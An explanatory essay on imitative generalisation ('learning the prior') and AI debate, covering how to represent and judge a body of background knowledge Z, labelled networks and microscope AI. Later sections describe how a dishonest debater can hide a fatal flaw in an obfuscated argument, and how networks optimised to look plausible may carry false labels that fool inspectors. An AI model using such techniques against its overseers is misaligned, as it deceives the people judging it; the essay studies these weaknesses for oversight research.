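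A distribution doesn't have a prior probability in the way that a single hypothesis does, so Prior(Z) needs a new meaning. Christiano replaced it with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between Z and the prior P that people started with:

KL(Z ‖ P) = Σ Z(h) log [Z(h) / P(h)],

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h, and Z(h) and P(h) are the probabilities that Z and P give to h. The divergence is zero if Z and P are the same. It grows as Z concentrates its weight on hypotheses that P thought unlikely. Suppose people's prior for R0 is spread evenly between 1 and 5. A Z that confines it to the range from 2 to 3 uses a quarter of the original range, so its divergence is log 4, or 2 bits. Confining it to between 2.4 and 2.5 uses a fortieth of the range, and costs 5.3 bits. The narrower Z wins only if its forecasts on D are better by more than the extra 3.3 bits.

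The search then maximises the fit to D minus this divergence. (The formula in Barnes's appendix has a plus sign before the divergence, but it should be a minus sign.) If Z puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the divergence is −log P(h), so subtracting it adds log P(h), which gives the original score as a special case.

Barnes wrote that with this change the result is exactly what a correct Bayesian update on all of D would give. That is true if the search scores how well a distribution fits by calculating the log probability of the data under each hypothesis and averaging these over Z. But Christiano said that P(y | x, Z) should itself reflect the uncertainty in Z. The plainest reading is that a person first averages the forecasts for each question and the search then takes the logarithm, which can give a different answer.

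Suppose a bus was late on six mornings out of ten, and a person gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, that it is late nine days in ten and that it is late one day in ten. Each late morning multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by 9 and each punctual one divides them by 9, so after ten mornings the odds are 81 to 1. A Bayesian therefore puts 0.99 on the first hypothesis and forecasts a late bus tomorrow with probability 0.89. If the search scores averaged forecasts, it selects a Z that puts only about 0.61 on the first hypothesis, because someone using that Z forecasts 0.59 every morning, which fits the record much better. In effect, this Z treats each day as a fresh draw between the two hypotheses. Here 0.59 is the better forecast, since neither hypothesis was right. The gap between the two forecasts closes when one hypothesis fits the data well, as the wolf entry did.

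*Notes on Learning the Prior* found the original texts somewhat ambiguous about what the search returns. Christiano asked for a full posterior, but he also described Z* as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that works best on past data. The explainer adopted the MAP reading, in which the search returns the single most probable Z, because the concrete descriptions of the method did not seem to support anything else. The two descriptions are compatible if the search chooses one text and that text states a distribution. For example, a guidebook might give a probability of 0.6 that huskies always have blue eyes, and it would still be one guidebook with one score. The difficulty is then to find a text that can state every uncertainty worth keeping, which is much harder for a theory of protein folding than for the colour of a dog's eyes.

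### Comparisons instead of probabilities

Few people could say whether the prior for a guidebook is 0.01 or 0.001. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* calls it unreasonable to ask them, and proposes asking instead which of two candidates is more plausible. The network then learns to assign scores that fit their choices, a method researchers had already used to train language models on human preferences. Christiano similarly suggested that people might report the ratio Prior(Z)/Prior(Z′) of two candidates rather than either prior. Neither change makes the search harder in principle, because the search depends only on how much better one candidate is than another. Adding the same constant to every log prior doesn't change which candidate wins.

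But the size of the difference matters, and a preference alone may not reveal it. Every labeller would choose the wolf entry over the snow entry whether the true ratio was 10,000 or 50. The ratio's size would make no difference in the original example, where the entries fit equally well. But if labellers using the snow entry gave each husky a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, that entry would fit better by 2.75 bits over 20 photographs and 8.25 bits over 60. The 60 photographs would outweigh a prior ratio of 50 (5.6 bits) but not one of 10,000 (13.3 bits). So the engineers need to estimate the ratio itself. They could ask people for rough ratios, as Christiano suggested, or insert intermediate entries, each about ten times less plausible than the last, so that four steps make up a factor of 10,000.

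Judgements about the data are easier to calibrate because, in Barnes's formal version, every question has a yes or no answer. If a person who assumes Z is true thinks "yes" is nine times as likely as "no", the probabilities must add up to 1, so they are 0.9 and 0.1.

### Why not just reward plausible explanations?

A commenter on Barnes's post suggested an apparently simpler way to reach the same goal: training a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding it when the prediction is right and penalising it when the explanation sounds fishy. This also uses human judgement to rule out crazy hypotheses, and it needs no separate search for Z. The commenter asked whether the two approaches differed in any important way.

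According to the answer in the thread, nothing in the simpler scheme forces the explanation to match the reasoning that produced the prediction, so the explanations need not show how the model will behave on new cases. Imitative generalisation measures the quality of Z by having people use it to make predictions.

In the husky example, a model under the simpler scheme might detect snow, output "husky", and add that the dog is large, fluffy and wolf-like. Its answers on D are right and its explanations sound sensible, so it gets full reward. Given a husky on grass, it detects no snow, outputs some other breed, and adds a sensible remark about the muzzle. People approved of the explanations, but the explanations had no effect on the answers. Under imitative generalisation, the same description would be in the guidebook, and a labeller would read it and answer "husky". If the guidebook described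 huskies badly, she would mislabel the photographs in D, and the guidebook's score would fall.

The difference comes from how each scheme uses the true answers in D. The simpler scheme trains the predictor directly on them, so it can pick up any pattern that predicts them, including one that nobody would accept. Christiano's scheme uses them only to choose Z, and trains f to match what people would answer rather than to be right about the world.

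Another commenter thought that f might nevertheless store knowledge about the world, since a network with so many parameters could use it to predict better. Christiano answered that there was nothing to gain. If Z contained no husky entry, a labeller who had to choose among 50 breeds might give "husky" a probability of 0.02. An f that somehow knew the dog was a husky and answered 0.9 would be penalised for failing to match her. Anything learned from D therefore has to go into Z, where people can judge it. Christiano expected Z to stay readable for the same reason, since its only use is to help a person make predictions. (This assumes that f really does copy people, including in cases that its training sample happened to miss.)

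A readable Z can still be uninformative. Barnes told Filan that the hypothesis "copy the output of this big neural net" would do very well on the training set. People can follow that instruction, but it leaves them no better off, because nobody knows what the network will output on D*. The human prior therefore has to penalize this hypothesis enough to outweigh its better fit. Suppose people give it a prior of 0.000001 and a readable guidebook a prior of 0.01, and it fits each example with a probability of 0.99, against the guidebook's 0.9. It starts 13.3 bits behind and gains 0.14 bits per example, so it overtakes the guidebook at the 97th example and is 124 bits ahead after 1,000.

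If a Z that tells people to trust the network predicts better on every example, a large D will outweigh any low prior that people would naturally give it. The readable guidebook therefore has to predict about as well as the network does. Barnes hoped that if the network contains any structure that people could extract and understand, a Z that explains this structure would beat one that relies on trusting a black box, because it would fit D equally well and have a higher prior. This seemed possible to her, but she found it very confusing how to write knowledge down so that such a Z would exist and the search could find it.

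## What form can the background knowledge take?

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes how to represent Z as the core difficulty of the scheme. A good form would hold everything a network could learn from D, since otherwise the network would predict better. People would also have to understand it, and a computer would have to be able to search through the alternatives. Networks are easy to search because their parameters are numbers, which gradient descent can change slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Prose can't be searched this way because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

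### Text that people can consult

Christiano's simplest Z is a few pages of text. A person can read it in minutes, judge it directly and use it to make forecasts, and people could guide the search for Z by proposing edits. This would be enough if a few pages could hold the important lessons of D. In a favourable case suggested by jon_crescent, a commenter on Christiano's post, D records the movements of the planets and Z might be the laws of physics.

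Dog breeds are a less favourable case. Barnes thought that explaining in words how to recognise a breed was probably much harder than showing someone a few examples, because people recognise dogs largely without thinking. She suggested adding diagrams to the guidebook. Pictures help with dogs because people are very good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold. Christiano objected more generally that forecasters with a few pages of notes would do worse than a person who had spent years practising on D, and that to be competitive they would have to do at least as well as a network fitted to D directly.

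He therefore proposed replacing the few pages with something like a library of books on important facts and rules of thumb. No one would read the whole library. Two models would debate what to predict about a question, assuming that everything in the library is true, and cite short passages to the judge. If the question were whether a town's reservoir will run dry next summer, one model might cite a page on evaporation in hot years and the other a table of how much water a new pipeline delivers. The judge would compare the two without reading anything else. Amplification could replace the debate, with many assistants each reading a small part of the library.

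*Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to letting a person spend a few hours on Wikipedia before every answer. The answers would be better than any unaided person's, and would still rest on human reasoning. (The explainer calls its own example a bit silly, since it is hard to see how a model without Wikipedia could learn to generalise from such answers.)

Barnes told Filan that the text might contain physical constants, laws of physics and principles for understanding history, justified only by their fit to the data. This would help with claims that debate handles badly, because a debater who relies on a faint pattern in D could cite the entry for it in Z. A debate could then end either in a reasoning step the judge can check or in something the search has already learned from D.

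With a library, debates have to produce the right prior as well as the right answers. Christiano thought this was only a slight extra demand, since a method that answers hard questions correctly must already weigh hypotheses sensibly. Judges can also use a library one passage at a time much more easily than they can decide how plausible the whole library is. Searching for a good library is also very hard, because there are a vast number of possible edits and no gradient to choose among them. Barnes gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. She thought a written version of everything it knows would be horribly inefficient to optimise, and that people using it would have no idea what was going on.

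### Text that nobody writes down

Christiano thought the text needed to express complex beliefs might be many orders of magnitude larger than the forecasting network. At 250 words a minute, one person would take about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. No computer would have to store the text, because a second network, M_Z, could produce it on demand by outputting the i-th word when given the number i. The debaters could then call up any passage they wanted to cite.

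One concern is that M_Z could hide something in a passage that nobody consults until D*. Christiano answered that the debaters who argue about Prior(Z) can also call up any word. A debater trying to show that Z is needlessly complicated would have a reason to point out, during the search, any passage that mattered only on D*. Every passage should therefore be scrutinized before anyone relies on it, although the scrutiny might be only implicit, somewhere in the tree of possible arguments.

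But he doubted that one long string of words would work, because the task would be too hard for M_Z. To produce word number 600 billion, M_Z would have to work out which sentence the word belongs to and what comes before it in the book, without having written any of the earlier text.

Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher who helped invent debate, wrote in January 2021 that nobody believed a wall of text was the right type of object for Z. He preferred a network that generates statements, probably each with a probability so that Z can include uncertain ones. People could also question the network. For example, whether "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" is true depends on what "fluffy" means, so they would separately ask the network to define "fluffy" and "husky". Someone labelling a photograph would need only the few statements relevant to it. The weakness of this form is the prior,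 because someone has to assign a joint probability to all the statements the network might generate.

### Objects explained by simpler objects

Christiano preferred a tree in which the objects at the top stand for complicated ideas. M_Z can explain each object in terms of slightly simpler ones, and so on down to text that a person can read. M_Z only has to produce one step of explanation at a time.

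He had already worked out a version of this, called *approval-maximizing representations*, for a related problem. Efficient AI systems will store information in forms that people can't read, and translating it into English may take far more space, perhaps many paragraphs for a single symbol. His construction starts with snippets of English that a person can understand in five seconds. A *message* is a snippet plus a list of other messages it refers to, with at most 1,000 snippets in total.

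An encoder model compresses each message into a single symbol of a new language, and a decoder model expands the symbol back into a message. People compare the expanded message with the original and judge how good the reconstruction is, so they never need to understand the symbol. Both models train on those judgements. In the next round, messages are made of the new symbols and are compressed in turn. Each round also trains a more capable assistant, which works directly in the new language and helps people judge the next round.

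| Language | Snippets of English behind one symbol | Time to read them at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| First new language | 1,000 | 83 minutes |
| Second | 1,000,000 | 58 days |
| Third | 1,000,000,000 | 158 years |

To find out what a symbol in the third language meant, a person would follow one branch of its explanation and ignore the others. This helps if the question depends on one branch. Each round of compression also loses something, since one symbol can't preserve everything in 1,000 symbols, and the people who judge later rounds depend on assistants from earlier ones. Christiano wrote that it was "completely unclear" whether the proposal was realistic. He claimed only that he saw no philosophical obstacle to supervising systems that think in terms people can't read.

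### A short code for a huge text

Searching for a good Z is still hard when Z is a tree represented by M_Z. Each candidate Z would be a different version of M_Z, and the imitator f would have to take an entire network as its input. Christiano thought this would take too much computation. He proposed training a single M_Z that takes a short code z as an extra input and produces a different body of knowledge for each code. Some video games similarly generate a whole landscape from a short number, with a different landscape for each number.

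The procedure has three stages:

1. People, with help from amplification, propose many bodies of background knowledge. M_Z learns to make proposals like theirs, and the code z determines which one it makes.
2. Debate or amplification trains f(y | x, z) and Prior(z). Whenever someone needs a passage of Z, M_Z produces it from z.
3. The search looks for the code with the highest score, calculated as before but with z in place of Z.

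People can't read the winning code, z*, only the knowledge that M_Z produces from it. But because z is a list of numbers, the search can follow a gradient. For example, a slight change to z might raise Z's estimate of how fast an epidemic spreads, and the search would keep the change if it improved the forecasts. Christiano hoped that learning to imitate people's proposals would be easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching over codes would be easier than searching over networks. He found both plausible but described training such an M_Z as an open problem in its own right.

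A short code also limits how much Z can learn from D. If z consists of 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds 16,000 bits, about as much as a page of plain text. Everything else in Z comes from M_Z, which learned it from people's proposals. If those people did not draw on D, everything that Z learns from a billion examples has to fit in those 16,000 bits. That is enough to set a few parameters and choose among theories that somebody had roughly in mind, but not to store the millions of small regularities that a large network picks up. A longer code could store them, but the search would lose much of its advantage as the code grew to the size of the network's own parameters.

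### A network with labels

In Barnes's other candidate, Z is a neural network together with notes that describe what its parts do, rather than text alone. In her example, one note might be that neuron 327 indicates dog ears, and another that the final neuron indicates whether the dog is a husky. A labeller takes the notes as true, runs the network on a photograph, and answers based on which parts are active. If the parts for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail are active, the labeller can also answer questions that the network's final output does not cover.

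This form is much easier to search. Engineers can first train the network on D in the ordinary way, so that it already contains useful features, and then adjust the parameters and the notes together, looking for the combination that people find most plausible and that leads them to the right answers on D.

A labelled network also allows parts of Z to remain unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. If Z were a text, it would have to take her through each image pixel by pixel, with calculations for finding edges, before it got to ears. With a labelled network, she can let the network find the ears and reason from there. People who study proteins would be in a similar position, since they have no sense that lets them see what the data show. But they would understand the unexplained parts no better than they understand any other network, so they would have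 to trust the labels a great deal.

### What is supposed to keep the labels true?

Suppose part of the network is annotated "pointed ears" but really detects boats. Barnes told Filan that this error would be detectable, because a labeller who relied on the annotation would get the dogs in D wrong. The fit to D would fall, and the search would discard the annotation.

A wrong label can also fit D perfectly. Huskies are the only dogs on snow in D, so a part that detects snow could be labeled "husky" without causing any mistakes. Barnes relies on the prior to rule this out. People can see which parts feed into which, and they would find it implausible that a "snow" part could switch on the "husky" part with no contribution from ears, tail or coat.

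Each check catches the mislabelling in its own example, but neither catches a third. Suppose the part that detects snow has the label "thick pale fur".

| What the part detects | Its label | Labeller's answers on D | How the wiring looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | Pointed ears | Often wrong | Makes no difference, since the fit is already poor |
| Snow | Husky | Right | Implausible, with no input from ears, tail or coat |
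| Snow | Thick pale fur | Right | Plausible, since fur, ears and muzzle together indicate a husky |

In the third row, the part receives its input from simpler parts that respond to whiteness and fine texture, as people would expect of a fur detector. It is active for every husky in D and for no other dog, so nothing in D contradicts the label "fur". But when the network is given a husky on grass, that part is inactive and the network's final neuron outputs some other breed.

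A sighted labeller would notice the dog's fur and distrust the label. The blind labeller could not, and neither could anyone whose network describes proteins. Photographs of other breeds on snow would also expose the error, but D contains none. If the false label led a labeller to give "greyhound" a probability of 0.05 where a true one would have led her to give 0.9, the false label would score 4.2 bits worse on each such photograph, and ten of them would probably be enough to reject it. The check on D fails in exactly the cases where D and D* differ in a way that nobody anticipated, which are the cases the scheme is meant to handle.

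Only the prior can still catch the error, and only if people trace the wiring below the labels, down to parts simple enough to check directly. The Alignment Research Center has since adopted roughly this standard for explaining networks. Its researchers never conclude that two neurons are correlated just because their activations were correlated on 100 samples, and they don't trust a component's behaviour on test inputs any more than they trust the whole network's. By that standard, a perfect record on D would not be evidence that the label "thick pale fur" was true.

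The joint search may also make false labels more likely. Olah, whose work the next part covers, had suggested with several co-authors that people might train models on feedback about their internal workings as well as their answers. They warned that engineers who optimise a model to look right in an inspection tool may end up with a model that fools them. Barnes's search rewards a network and its labels for looking plausible to people, so a false explanation that people couldn't tell from a true one would score just as well.

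### Microscope AI

Chris Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI studied what happens inside neural networks. He and his colleagues had an idea, which he called *microscope AI*, that closely resembles Barnes's labelled networks. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he wrote after long discussions with Olah, although the interpretation is his own. Engineers would train a model to predict a large body of data, then inspect its inner workings to find out what it had learned about the world. They would use that knowledge in their own decisions and never use the model's predictions. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give people all the linguistic knowledge the system had picked up instead of translations.

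Barnes saw two safety benefits: nobody would have to deploy anything resembling an agent, and people could examine each concept before relying on it. She described imitative generalisation as a search directly over things people can understand, whereas microscope AI trains a network first and translates it afterwards. Ordinary training, with its inductive bias, chooses the network in microscope AI, so if the network has learned that snow means husky, an inspector must find the mistake and remove it. Imitative generalisation makes plausibility part of the search, which should steer it away from the snow rule. But it also puts pressure on the network to look plausible, which microscope AI doesn't, so the microscope version is somewhat more trustworthy as evidence about what ordinary training finds.

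Both ideas require that everything a network knows can be written in a form people can read. Olah thought it could. He imagined something like running a compiler backwards to turn a network into readable code. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network. A reader asked what "faithful" could mean here, since networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code mostly doesn't. Olah had also noticed that more capable image classifiers tended to have clearer concepts. He expected this trend to continue up to about human level, after which he thought the concepts would stay clear but become alien. Hubinger suggested that people with amplified help might still follow them.

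People can extract some of a network's knowledge. According to Barnes, the Clarity team learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by using OpenAI's Microscope, a public collection of images showing what the neurons in several networks respond to. More recently, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues found new strategic concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. But neither effort came close to extracting everything a network knows, and a competitive Z would have to include nearly all of it. Olah himself thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI agents, and placed more hope in using the same tools to audit models before release.

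### Z as the network itself

In his original post, Christiano imagined a Z much larger than a neural network, which another network would store in compressed form. About a year later, in a comment exchange with jon_crescent, he said he had largely moved away from that picture. He expected Z to be roughly the size of the weights of a network trained on D, because those weights are already a compressed version of D and Z only has to compete with them. He also thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the *unaligned* network, the one that ordinary training on D would produce, and that a separate model that states what the network knows would not be enough.

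jon_crescent asked whether people with amplified help could simply consult D itself while they answered questions, with no Z at all. Christiano replied that they would still have to work out what to do with D, at least as well as ordinary training does and without creating new safety problems. jon_crescent had already said that a Z much smaller than D would clearly be better, because the search has to digest D only once and every later question benefits.

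Christiano's main reservation was that finding such a Z seemed really hard, and "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem," which was that people could not tell how a trained network would behave on D*. If Z has to look much like that network's weights, the scheme helps only if people can understand Z.

Irving also thought that Z would probably end up as network weights, but he planned to use them differently. In his version, the network generates statements only when someone asks, and people judge those statements without needing to examine the network's internal workings. At first he thought that this would turn the scheme into debate with *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question separate copies of an opponent that have not seen one another's answers. He changed his mind while writing because a debate follows one line of argument, and he thought the scheme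 would add a way of checking that the network's statements were consistent across many separate conversations.

Either way, Z is now expected to be less readable than first proposed. In the 2020 proposal, a person could read Z, or at least any page of it she chose. By 2021, Christiano was considering only the case in which people have plenty of time to examine a Z as large as a network. He left the case of limited time for later, expecting it to be straightforward. At one parameter a second, a network with a billion parameters would take 32 years to read, and the reader would understand nothing without labels. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z is close to the weights, imitative generalisation may reduce to a version of microscope AI, and it might make sense to work directly on understanding networks.

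Some of the scheme would remain after the collapse. Researchers who explain networks have trouble deciding whether an explanation is right, and Barnes's version lets them test one by checking whether a person who relies on it answers the questions in D correctly. The snow detector shows that passing this test is not enough, but an explanation that failed it would plainly be missing something. People would also still choose between networks by how plausible they find each one.

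Irving did not expect people to understand everything. He took Christiano to be hoping that debate and amplification could reproduce the network's own structure almost exactly, and he doubted that this was practical. He thought people would need a rule for setting some questions aside and admitting that they did not know the answer, and he hoped they could settle enough questions for this to work. When he read *Notes on Learning the Prior* in 2022, he added that if some of the knowledge in a network is statistical, he did not see how anyone could explain that part to people without some simplifying assumption.

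## How can people judge a body of knowledge too large to read?

Answering one question takes only a few passages of a huge Z, but judging Prior(Z) requires assessing all of it, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes as a much bigger problem. The commenter who doubted people's priors for even simple statements had raised the same difficulty with Barnes. The commenter had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a probability to all the claims in Z together. Working it out piece by piece might fail too, because the pieces could interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

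### A thousand claims at once

The most direct reading of Prior(Z) is the probability that every claim in Z is true. If the claims are independent, this is the product of their probabilities. If they are all paraphrases of a single claim, it is the probability of that claim, however many paraphrases Z contains.

| Probability of each claim | All 1,000 true, if unrelated | All 1,000 true, if paraphrases |
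|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |

If each claim has a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 14.5 bits for the unrelated claims and about 0.01 bits for the paraphrases. The wolf entry beat the snow entry by only 13.3 bits, so a mistake about how claims depend on one another could reverse a judgement with that margin.

A low probability does no harm by itself, because the search only compares candidates. But if two claims in Z contradict each other, the probability that all of its claims are true is zero, however good the rest may be. A large Z with one contradiction therefore ranks below any short Z without one.

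### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving worked on this problem in notes from January 2021, which appeared in 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior* with comments by Shah and Hubinger. He thought people could perhaps assign probabilities to single statements about huskies, but he did not see how to combine those probabilities.

A network could output that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. It could also output that a husky is a *big*, fluffy dog, that it is *very similar* to a wolf, or that it is closely related to wolves. If each statement has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is also about 0.9, because they are nearly always true or false together. If the network adds that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, the joint probability falls to about 0.8, because tomatoes have almost nothing to do with huskies.

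Networks typically represent sentences as points in a continuous space, so there should be a path of small steps from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment in which Bowman and colleagues used a language model to produce similar paths. The sentences along them were almost always grammatical and often stayed on one topic for short stretches.

Each statement on such a path depends strongly on its neighbours, and it can have tens or hundreds of them. A person therefore can't assume that a statement is independent of everything else once they know a few related ones. Sorting the statements into separate topics doesn't work either, because a path between two topics passes through statements that belong partly to both.

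One of Bowman's paths also placed contradictory sentences side by side, with "i can't do it" immediately before "i can do it". If Z contained both as flat assertions, its prior would be zero. Attaching a probability to each statement, as Irving suggested, would help, but people would then have to judge many probabilities instead of many claims.

### Small groups and a four-sided die

Irving thought people reach opinions about whole books by framing the argument in terms of a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. He noted that this leaves room for cheating, because someone who wants Z to look implausible can pick statements that seem unrelated but aren't, and multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. He hoped something similar might work for Z, and called the idea the *n-way assumption*, which says that the probabilities of all groups of n statements,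 for some modest n, are enough to calculate the probability of the whole.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses one roll of a fair four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. Each event in the table is a set of results and happens if the die shows one of them.

| Three events | Each event | Any two together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
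| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first row, a roll of 1 makes all three events happen, while in the second no roll does. Someone who knew only the probabilities of single events and pairs could not tell the rows apart. Three separate coin flips would also give 1/2 for each head and 1/4 for each pair of heads, but 1/8 for all three. If a debate about Z depended on three events like these, a dishonest debater could truthfully cite every pair as evidence for a false total.

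The gap can be much wider with more claims. Suppose people give each of 1,000 claims a probability of 0.99 and correctly judge that each pair is exactly as likely to be true as if the two claims were unrelated. The probability that all 1,000 are true could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.09. It is 0.09 if the errors come in bunches, so that exactly eleven randomly chosen claims are false 90% of the time, exactly ten are false 1% of the time, and none are false the other 9%. It is 0 if there is always at least one false claim somewhere. The average number of false claims is ten in both cases, and the probability of each pair is the same, so checking pairs can't distinguish them.

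Raising n from two to three or ten doesn't remove the problem, since similar counterexamples exist for groups of any size. It is still unclear whether an approximate version could be good enough. Shah objected that a sufficiently capable system would eventually find the cases where the approximation fails and build deceptive arguments on them, so n might have to grow as systems improved. Irving thought this didn't follow. Computers round off numbers, but a well-designed calculation has a known limit on the resulting error, and no system, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. If researchers understood how the n-way assumption fails, they could perhaps leave a safety margin large enough to cover the failures. Irving offered this as a hope, and his alternative answer was that he was not sure learning the prior works.

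This research problem is reasonably clear. Researchers would have to describe the patterns of dependence that mislead people who see only small parts of Z, then either keep those patterns out of Z or show that a short counterargument always exposes them. Neither the 2021 notes nor the 2022 explainer proposes a solution.

### Judging one change at a time

Barnes replied to the commenter that people, with the help of amplification, only need to assess whether a change to Z makes it more or less plausible, and don't have to calculate Prior(Z). She was unsure how much of an obstacle would remain in practice.

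This does avoid the need for an absolute number, but the errors add up over a long search. Suppose the search reaches its final Z through 10,000 edits, and people estimate how much each one changes the log prior. (The figures that follow are invented.)

- If their estimates are off by about 0.1 bits in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the total is off by about 10 bits.
- If they are too generous by just 0.01 bits every time, which means overrating the plausibility of each new version by 0.7 per cent, the total is off by 100 bits.
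- If the search picks the best-looking of ten equally good edits at each step, and the random errors are again about 0.1 bits, it tends to pick an edit that people have overrated. The average excess is about 0.15 bits per step, or 1,500 bits in all.

The last case is the most worrying, because the search itself creates the bias. Simple comparisons have a related weakness. An edit that lowers Z's plausibility by 0.05 bits probably looks harmless to everyone, but 10,000 of them lower it by 500 bits. Similarly, no single step on Irving's path from huskies to tomatoes looks like a change of subject. People could guard against this in a two-page Z by comparing the latest version with the first, but if Z is the size of a library, they can't read either version.

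Engineers could check for some of these errors by reaching the same Z through two different sequences of edits and comparing the totals. If the totals disagree, some judgements were wrong. But if people consistently overrate some kind of claim, both totals will contain the same mistake.

People also can't judge an edit by itself. Adding "the reservoir is 40 metres deep" is a small change if Z contains nothing else about the reservoir, but it makes Z contradict itself if page 70,000 gives the depth as 20 metres. Judging the edit means estimating how probable the new claim is given everything else in Z, so someone has to search Z for anything that bears on it.

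### Could two models argue it out?

Two debaters could do this search, as Barnes suggested to Filan. Shah sketched a version in his exchange with Irving. Debater A claims that Prior(Z) is 10^−30, because the first half of the text has a probability of 10^−13 and the second half, given the first, 10^−17. Debater B accepts the figure for the first half but puts the second at 10^−11, which makes the total 10^−24. They split the second half in two and keep splitting the part they dispute until it is a single sentence. For a text of a million sentences, this takes about 20 splits.

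Suppose the last sentence says that a husky is a type of dog. A argues that this sentence has a probability of 0.99 on its own and that nothing in the rest of Z materially changes this. Irving objected that people judge only one or two statements at the end of such a debate, so the method seems to assume that small groups of statements determine the whole. Shah replied that the debaters can go on to argue about how the rest of Z affects the sentence, quoting from Z as they would from any large reference work. If that were impossible, he said, ordinary debate should have the same problem.

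Irving disagreed, because a method may work for some questions and not others. Neither he nor Shah could say what the transcripts would look like or whether a person could check them. Irving took this as evidence that a workable protocol might not exist, or at least would take work to find.

In the die example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} together make {1, 4} certain and {2, 3} impossible, but learning only one of them leaves both probabilities unchanged. A debater might therefore have to cite two passages together to show that the rest of Z changes the probability of a sentence. A judge could follow that argument, but probably not one that depended on 300 passages together.

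### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate has a more general weakness, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In its experiments, people who knew physics debated physics questions in front of judges who didn't. A dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater might be sure there was a mistake but unable to say where.

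Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. A dishonest debater wants to argue that it has no factors except 1 and itself. He picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it, choosing X so that a factor is about equally likely to be on either side. His opponent can run a quick test which proves that the number has factors, so she knows that one of the claims is false, but she can't tell which. If she could do that reliably, she could factorise RSA-2048. He then splits whichever half she challenges in the same way, and the process repeats. She has a proof that her test works, but he can say about her proof what she says about his argument, that it contains a mistake somewhere and he doesn't know where.

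Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to fool a judge. They were more worried by a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and argues both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, it can't imply something false, and if A is false, the first step fails. The debater then defends each step in the same way, with a new statement. After 20 rounds, the argument has about a million steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

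To the judge, a long honest argument looks very similar to one with a hidden mistake. In both cases, each step she checks holds up, one debater says the whole argument can be trusted, and the other says it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge can't simply ask both debaters to write everything out, because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out, a computation may be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in a form people can check.

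The evidence for the problem is suggestive but not strong. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had not robustly shown in experiments that debaters can do this in general. They had built and examined a number of such arguments and concluded that a debater could get good at making them with practice. She still thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped.

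Barnes and Christiano mentioned learning the prior as a possible remedy for this problem, since a debater could cite Z instead of a long argument. But if Z is too large to read, people need debate or something like it to judge Prior(Z), and the problem returns. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a Z with a million statements contains no contradiction. He can split this into claims about the first half, the second half, and pairs with one statement from each half. His opponent may conclude from Z's absurd predictions that there is a contradiction, but she may have no idea which of the roughly 500 billion pairs of statements to challenge.

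### A debater who only estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules by giving the two debaters different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and splits the answer into a few subclaims. The *estimator* says how probable the subclaims are, and does not have to find a mistake. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim too. A person's judgement settles the last round. The prover's reward grows with the size of the error she exposes.

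Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover must pick one. It is most likely true, so its estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats this, the next error is about 0.01. She gains almost nothing, though she would probably have won under the older rules.

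But a dishonest estimator can do the same to an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true, he can give each a probability of 0.9 and conclude that at least one is probably false. The prover can show an error of only 0.1 on any one subclaim. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if she can answer every subquestion correctly and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of a wrong answer is at most ε for each subclaim, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε.

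In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse that claim, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The claim "all ten subclaims are true" is much more fragile. If each subclaim is wrong one time in a hundred, and never two at once, the claim is wrong ten times in a hundred, so ρ is 10.

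Training takes roughly ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. An argument that splits ten ways in each of six rounds covers a million claims. If ρ is 2, training takes about 64 debates. If ρ is 10, it takes about a million, which is no better than having the debaters check every claim.

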